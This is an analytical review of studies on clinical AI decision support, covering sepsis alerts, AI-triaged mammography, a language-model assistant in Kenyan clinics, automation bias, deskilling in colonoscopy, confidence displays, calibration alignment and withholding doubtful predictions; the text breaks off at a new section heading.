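The most favourable large study of a sepsis warning system, published by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. When the system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), raises an alert, a clinician evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% in relative terms. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients who received it.

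The study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals that had TREWS with hospitals that lacked it, and it did not assign response times at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has a fever and an obvious infection, and such patients may be easier to save. Suppose that, however fast anyone responds, 10% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 25% of those with a confusing illness die. If 70% of the quickly confirmed patients and 48% of the others were obvious cases, their death rates would be 14.5% and 17.8%. That gap is also 3.3 points, even though the alert had no benefit in this example.

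Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, so a gap like this would have to come from things the records missed. The bias could also run the other way, if clinicians hurried to the sickest patients. The result is good evidence that a prompt response goes with better survival, and it makes a benefit from the alerts plausible, but it does not show how many patients would have died without them. The evaluation was also not independent. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that Johns Hopkins developed TREWS with a company, Bayesian Health.

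Stronger evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies and found only three that measured what happened in real care. One was the TREWS study, another compared results before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and the third was the randomised Thai trial, which found that patients received antibiotics sooner.

### A risk score that assigns radiologists

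In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds or within two years of their last one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results:

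| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the new method if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate with the new method was 0.88 times the rate with the old one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that standard but did not prove a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in earlier analyses the new method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and detected more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

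It is less clear how much women benefited from having the extra cancers found. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared later, when treatment is harder, and some might never have caused trouble. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helped the woman. The expert panel behind the European paper leans towards a real benefit, since most of the additional tumours were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data on later screening rounds and deaths from breast cancer would give a firmer answer.

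The MASAI rule tolerates errors by the AI system. A false alarm leads to one extra reading, and a radiologist still reads the scan when a cancer gets a low score. That reading matters because the AI system does score some cancers low. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening got a score of 10 from the version used in MASAI, and 93.5% got that score from a newer version. For interval cancers, both figures were about 45%. A hospital that updates the software therefore changes the share of cancers its cut-off flags, even if the cut-off stays at 10.

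### Language models in Kenyan clinics

The largest studies of language-model support that followed patients after their visits come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult system checks what a clinician enters in a patient's record and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, with written advice. The colours indicate severity, not how likely the model is to be right. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system and found no significant difference in the outcomes patients reported.

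*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others.

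The trial was planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Expert reviewers did find better notes, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. If those improvements help patients, the benefit was too small or too slow for this trial to detect. The system ran on GPT-4o, so newer models might do better.

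The reviewers rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert outputs as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, is less reassuring. It found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records from 2024, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. The tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's first draft in 118 records.

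### What the successes have in common

In the more successful cases, a prediction led to one specific action that someone carried out. A high mammography score brought in a second radiologist, and a TREWS alert brought a clinician to evaluate the patient. In the earlier trial of 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag also sent a message to a pharmacist. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, though it accepts that the two systems also differ in their data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

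A second reading or a bedside check also has a small H and a potentially large B, so a low threshold makes sense and a moderate error in the probability seldom changes the right decision. There would be less room for error if hospitals used the same scores to start risky drugs or to send patients home.

None of these systems relied on a clinician to compare a calibrated probability with a threshold. MASAI set one cut-off for everyone and tested it together with the software and the radiologists. Its result supports the combination as a whole, and a score that only ranked the scans could have produced the same result.

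## How people use advice, with and without a stated confidence

Most decision support comes without a fixed rule for acting on its output. A doctor decides how much weight to give the output, so patients benefit only if the doctor follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Researchers often measure how well doctors do this by planting errors in the advice.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the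 other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
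| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect on the altered cases because they include three other cases on which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points instead of 14. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

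Over-reliance explains only part of that gap, because on the altered cases physicians lost correct advice as well as receiving wrong advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% on these cases without advice, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. Then 10 of the 28 points would be lost help and 18 would be harm from wrong advice. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the actual split is unknown. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial also had no untrained group. The twenty hours of training may therefore have reduced over-reliance, though they did not prevent it.

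Sánchez describes a smaller experiment that did compare people with their own unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The AI had marked nothing in these cases, and the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose cases with an unusually large number of AI errors.

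Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In another experiment in the same review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced, who still followed many of the errors. Experienced clinicians may gain less from good AI advice, according to Jackson and colleagues, but they also seem to lose less from bad advice.

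A real product would make far fewer mistakes than the experiment's 12 in 40. That would reduce the total harm, but radiologists could also have more reason to trust each suggestion and less practice at spotting a bad one, so they might follow a higher share of the errors in a clinic than they did in the experiment. However, the experiment involved no real patients, which may have led radiologists to follow a higher share of errors than they would in a clinic.

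Some of this behaviour has little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Physicians also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 US physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be under-reliance, or asked the model poor questions.

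Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI also influence whether they accept its advice. To judge each piece of advice on its merits instead, clinicians need some way to tell whether it deserves trust, such as their own skill or a signal from the system.

### Whether skill fades

Doctors who get used to AI pointing things out might become worse at noticing them without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%)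 and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and his colleague Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected "the extent and consistency" of the drop, according to an article on The Hospitalist's website. But the study did not randomly assign centres to adopt the software, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres adopted the software. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined. Differences in the patients or the season could also have affected the results.

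A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It found no lasting change in the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor detected at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

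| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate was higher than at the start, mostly because three doctors with below-average rates performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase.

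For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the change was wide enough to include a fall from 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when the researchers measured their performance on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the experience the doctors gained during the study could have hidden a loss.

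A clinic that always has the software running might accept some loss in its doctors' unaided skill. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both gains are larger than the Polish decline. The loss would matter more if the software broke down, or if the clinic relied on its doctors to notice that the software had become less accurate.

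### What a confidence display changes

A stated confidence could help clinicians save their effort for doubtful advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did this 100 times with help from a neural network and 100 times without.

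Half of the pharmacists saw only ticks showing whether the pills matched the reference in colour, shape, imprint and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of the network's predicted probabilities. The researchers produced it by running each image through the network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout. The network normally identified 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

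| Bottle and AI advice | Cases per pharmacist | Correct decisions without AI | With AI, no confidence shown | With AI and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
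| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The cases without AI had no advice, so the table repeats one figure for all bottles with the wrong pills and another for all bottles with the right ones.

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing confidence acted as a safeguard when the AI advised accepting the wrong pills. The evidence is very weak, because each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw only two such cases. Those who saw the confidence display caught 25 of the 30 errors, and those who saw the AI's advice without it caught 23. Pharmacists with no AI caught wrong pills at almost the same rate as those with the display.

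The other rows contain many more decisions. With the display, pharmacists caught about 14 more wrong bottles that the AI had correctly flagged, and rejected about 12 fewer good bottles that it had wrongly flagged. But they also rejected about 46 more good bottles that the AI had correctly approved, which made their overall accuracy lower. This was probably because some histograms showed uncertainty about a correct answer.

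A less accurate system can still be better, because giving a patient the wrong drug is usually much worse than checking a bottle twice. But wrong pills are much rarer in a pharmacy than in this experiment, where they made up 24% of the bottles. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, if the AI's advice was always right and pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, the confidence display would lead them to catch about 0.6 more wrong bottles per 1,000 and needlessly reject about 50 more correct ones. The display would be worth using if letting one wrong bottle through was more than about 80 times as bad as a needless rejection, which could well be true for a dangerous drug.

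These rates are uncertain because only 15 pharmacists used each display, so a few unusually cautious people could have shifted the results. Pharmacists who saw the confidence display also trusted the AI more, and they decided faster except when the AI wrongly flagged correct pills. A hospital would want this pattern if the displayed confidence were a good guide to errors, but otherwise the added trust and speed would be risky.

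### A traffic light from other models

The clearest benefit of a confidence cue appeared in a second trial by the team that ran the earlier trial with planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case.

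The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the group scored about 15 points higher on those cases. That would be a useful improvement, though the confidence interval also includes a very small one.

The trial cannot show which part of the display helped. The reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may have made physicians more careful with every case, and the lights may have added little. Or the lights may have produced the whole benefit by showing physicians which cases to check. This matters in practice because a general reminder is easy to add, whereas a light for each case requires a reliable way to detect errors.

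Qazi and colleagues based the light on the mean rating that three language models from different families gave each recommendation, not on ChatGPT's own confidence. The errors may also have been easy for these models to catch, because the researchers had inserted advice that no competent model would normally give. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own may be harder to catch if models with similar training data make them too. The light could then turn green on a mistake and make physicians more likely to follow it.

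A confidence cue can change behaviour without improving accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model, four right and four wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker for more uncertain ones. They could search the web or open links to check the answers.

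Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays made them less sure of their own answers but did not increase agreement. People who saw a score for each reasoning step also checked less themselves, perhaps because the scores made them feel that someone had already checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current models often produce, so their results apply to typical scores rather than well-calibrated ones. The three displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain why their results differed. The form of the display and the difficulty of the task both seem to matter, as with prediction sets, which helped people on some image tasks but not on others.

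### Why a calibrated confidence can mislead

Better calibration would not solve every problem, because the person reading the estimate usually has information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI estimates the risk of appendicitis from blood tests alone, while a surgeon has seen the same tests and also examined the patient's abdomen. The table shows 400 hypothetical patients, grouped by the AI's estimate and by the surgeon's opinion before seeing that estimate.

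| AI's stated risk | Surgeon's opinion | Patients | Have appendicitis | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unlikely | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 10% | Likely | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 40% | Unlikely | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 40% | Likely | 160 | 72 | 45% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Appendicitis is present in 20 of the 200 patients it gives a 10% risk and in 80 of the 200 it gives a 40% risk. The surgeon's opinion is also informative, since 47% of the patients in the "likely" group have appendicitis and only 7% of the others do.

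But among the patients the surgeon suspects are ill, those with the lower AI estimate are more likely to be ill. When the blood tests are abnormal, they are often why the surgeon is suspicious, so the AI's 40% is based on evidence the surgeon has already used. If the surgeon is worried despite normal tests, the examination must have revealed something striking that the AI's estimate doesn't include.

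Suppose an operation is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%. The best policy is to operate on the 20 suspected patients with an AI estimate of 10% and not on the 160 with an estimate of 40%. A surgeon who treats a higher AI estimate as a reason to operate would never choose this policy. Someone who decides how to act on a score after hearing a person speak, such as a call screener in a child-welfare office, could face the same difficulty.

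Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call a decision rule monotone if a rise in the AI's confidence or the person's own never changes the decision from "act" to "don't act". They proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule. This can happen even if the AI gives the exact probability for the information it has, because the person may have other information.

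The property that prevents this problem is alignment between the two confidences. Let a be the AI's stated probability and h the person's own confidence before seeing it. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(ill | a, h) ≤ P(ill | a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

When both the AI and the person are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group must be at least as likely to be ill. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the appendicitis example, it is 60% − 45%, or 15 percentage points.

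Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also proved a limit on the loss from imperfect alignment. If alignment holds to within α, some monotone rule loses at most α × (B + 1.5H) per patient compared with the best rule, where B and H are the benefit and harm in the threshold formula. With an operation threshold of 50%, B and H are equal, so the limit for the surgeon is 0.15 × 2.5, or 0.375 of B per patient. The actual loss is only 0.01 of B per patient. The best monotone rule is to operate on nobody, which forgoes the net gain from operating on the 20 patients. Those operations would help 12 and harm 8, a net gain of 4B across all 400 patients. The loss can therefore be small even when alignment is poor, although only good alignment guarantees it.

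One remedy is multicalibration that groups cases by the person's own confidence. The system would ask for the surgeon's opinion first and then give a probability that is calibrated for patients about whom surgeons hold that opinion. In the example, it would state 60% for the 20 suspected patients with normal blood tests and 45% for the 160 with abnormal ones. A surgeon could then safely treat a higher number as a stronger reason to operate.

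This requires the eventual diagnoses and records of what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's estimate, which hospitals rarely collect. Small groups are a problem here too, since 20 patients are too few to tell a 60% risk from a 45% one.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational person's decisions will be monotone, but this is open to question. A surgeon who knew that the AI used only blood tests could reason that normal tests and a worrying examination together suggest an unusual case, and could learn to give the AI's low estimate little weight. Telling clinicians what information a model uses might therefore achieve part of what multicalibration would. But the surgeon would need to see many such patients, and find out what happened to them, to learn how much to discount the estimate.

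### Testing the theory with cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people in an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards in the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Players won a point for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

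The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated for the first three groups of players. For each probability it gave, half of the piles contained more red cards than that probability implied and half contained fewer. In the group with the worst alignment, players tended to see a sample with too few red cards when the pile had more of them and too many when it had fewer, so players who felt less sure of red were often looking at the piles with more red cards. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw a sample biased in the opposite direction. A fourth group saw the same cards as the badly aligned group, but the researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players.

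| Cards and AI | Maximum alignment error | Gain in best final guesses after a poor first guess, compared with the badly aligned group |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cards, original AI | 0.20 | – |
| Misleading cards, adjusted AI | 0.12 | 2 points |
| Exaggerated cards, original AI | 0.10 | At least 15 points |
| Fair cards, original AI | 0.06 | At least 15 points |

A guess counted as "best" if it named the colour that made up most of the pile, whether or not the drawn card matched it. Players who started with the wrong colour were much more likely to correct themselves in the two groups with good alignment.

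The researchers produced most of the difference in alignment by changing the cards that players saw, which is like giving doctors different patients or different symptoms. The 15-point gain therefore does not show what a hospital could achieve by changing its software. To limit this problem, the researchers compared only rounds with a similar first guess, but the players still had different evidence. Only the fourth group shows the effect of changing the AI's number without changing the players' evidence, and the gain there was 2 points. The evidence for a gain was strong when a player's first guess was already the best one, but weak when it was poor.

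Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think that more data and finer adjustments would increase the gain, since the fourth group still had an alignment error of 0.12. They may be right, but the game favoured the theory in some ways. Players had no training to unlearn, every round used the same simple kind of evidence, and the AI was calibrated by design. Clinicians would differ in what they notice and what they mean by "fairly sure".

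Alignment might also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. If a doctor has five levels of confidence and the AI can state 100 probabilities, there are 500 combinations, and without alignment the doctor may have to learn the right action for each one. With perfect alignment, the doctor has to learn only five thresholds, one for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that this structure can reduce the total loss from mistakes during learning. Their proof assumes that the person finds out the true answer after every decision. This is realistic when a laboratory later reports a culture for a suspected infection, but much less so when a patient goes home and never returns.

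### Clinical trials of uncertainty displays

No clinical trial has yet reported the effect of adding an uncertainty interval to an otherwise identical probability. UCSF's planned trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), should do so. The researchers plan to have 100 clinicians each read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. Some predictions will come with a 95% confidence interval, and half of all predictions will be deliberately misleading. The university listed the trial as not yet recruiting in May 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

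The trial will also test a way of combining the AI's evidence with the clinician's own opinion. Clinicians first estimate the probability of each diagnosis from the patient's history. In some cases, the display then updates that estimate instead of giving a separate probability:

updated odds = clinician's odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the new evidence is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. With a ratio of 4, a clinician who started at 20% would see 50%, and one who started at 50% would see 80%. The calculation works well if the clinician's first estimate and the AI's result rest on separate evidence. If the first estimate already reflected the blood tests that the AI used, as the surgeon's did, the calculation would count those tests twice and give a number that was too extreme. The trial reduces this risk by asking for the first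 estimate when clinicians have seen only the history, though on a busy ward they may already have read the results.

Another trial has finished but has no published results yet. FindATrial's *How different AI displays change clinicians' confidence when predicting preterm birth* describes a comparison of AI displays among obstetricians and gynaecologists. The trial directory Syfrah (2026) lists the main outcome as the Brier score of the doctors' own confidence in their decisions after seeing the AI's output. This could show whether a display makes doctors better at judging when they are wrong, which accuracy alone would not measure.

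## Withholding doubtful predictions

A system can also withhold a doubtful prediction and leave the case to the doctor, which researchers call abstention or deferral. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on classifiers that could refuse to answer. Usually, the system withholds an answer when the model's confidence in it falls below a cut-off. Scientist AI's guardrail instead outputs "noprediction" when an answer might cause harm, whether or not the answer is doubtful.

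A higher confidence cut-off withholds more wrong predictions but also more correct ones. Suppose a model misreads 110 of 1,000 scans. Suppose also that doctors accept every prediction they see, and misread 20% of the scans when they see no prediction.

| Confidence cut-off | Predictions shown | Wrong predictions shown | Correct predictions withheld | Total errors, including the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
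| None | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 0 | 110 |
| 70% | 900 | 70 (7.8%) | 60 | 90 |
| 85% | 750 | 35 (4.7%) | 175 | 85 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 (2.0%) | 400 | 110 |

Without the model, the doctors would misread 200 scans. The best of these cut-offs is 85%. When the model's confidence is between 70% and 85%, it gets 35 of 150 scans wrong (23%), and the doctors do slightly better. Between 85% and 95%, it gets 25 of 250 wrong (10%), and the doctors do worse.

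A cut-off helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, and they did not in Bench's noisy heart recordings. The doctors also have to be better than the model at the cases they receive. The model misreads 40 of the 100 scans with the lowest confidence, and if the doctors misread just as many, handing those scans over would not reduce errors.

The last column of the table also assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" does as well as one who has never had a model. Most studies of abstention assume this, because they collect the model's answers and the doctors' answers separately and then combine them in a simulation. If the message led doctors to misread 30% of the withheld scans instead of 20%, the total at the 85% cut-off would be 110 errors, no better than showing every prediction.

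### Testing the assumption on clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a vignette study of 259 clinicians in nine US states. The vignettes described 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient struggles to breathe. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of these. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning that it was likely.

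Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The second group first had to acknowledge that a deferral did not mean the model had ruled the condition out. The table covers only treatment decisions where the model's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was correct but the researchers would have withheld it.

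| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given to patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing wrong predictions increased both needless and missed treatments. Withholding them prevented the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues warn that this could be a bad trade-off in respiratory failure, where missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Still, withholding wrong predictions did better than showing them, with the rate of needless treatment 14 percentage points lower and the rate of missed treatment only 1 point higher.

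The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The main analysis compared each group with the cases done without AI, so it did not test whether the 5-point advantage of withholding doubtful predictions over showing them could be due to chance. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have added to the errors in the later ones.

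Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, leading clinicians to overlook the others. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may give diuretics and forget the antibiotics.

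Treating a withheld prediction as reassuring could be especially dangerous when the model uses a real confidence cut-off. Suppose 8% of patients have COPD, and a calibrated model withholds its prediction whenever it estimates a patient's risk at between 30% and 70%. A patient whose prediction is withheld then has a risk of at least 30%, several times the average.

Experience with decision support tools may limit the rise in missed treatments when a tool withholds its prediction. Withholding raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Their profession probably does not explain the result, because missed treatments rose by 11 points among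 physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. More training in what a withheld prediction means might also reduce missed treatments, but the study did not test this.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no hospital could do with a new patient. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, compared with 70% at the 85% cut-off in the worked example. A real system would also show some confident mistakes, so withholding would probably help clinicians less than it did in the study. The results cover only the predictions marked for withholding, so they do not show whether the tool as a whole was useful. The model was right about 91% of the time on the remaining predictions, which every clinician using the AI saw.

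### Why deferral helped with wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues found that people made better decisions when a message told them the model had deferred. The task was to say whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system accepted the model's answer when the model's score was clearly high or low and sent the other pictures to a person. It deferred on about 1% of pictures, which would reduce the number people had to check from about 109,000 a month to 1,000. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

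The researchers then asked 198 members of the public to judge 80 of the deferred pictures each, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. Participants were correct 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only that the model had deferred. Adding the model's prediction to the deferral message lowered accuracy to about 59%, and showing the prediction alone lowered it to about 56%.

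The predictions did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. When the model was right, most participants already agreed with it, so its answer could change few of their answers. When it was wrong, participants were close to guessing and easier to mislead. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The overlap also limits how much deferral can help. Without seeing predictions, participants were right on about 66% of the pictures the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would classify about 60% of the deferred pictures correctly, barely more than the model.

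Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder. The clinicians in the respiratory study also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, but their decisions did not improve. One likely reason for the difference is that people answered only one question about each wildlife picture, so a deferral could not direct their attention to a different answer. The wildlife study had no group that worked entirely without AI. All its participants had practised with the model, and they saw pictures with and without messages in the same session, so the study tested the assumption behind the simulations less directly.

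### Choosing what to withhold

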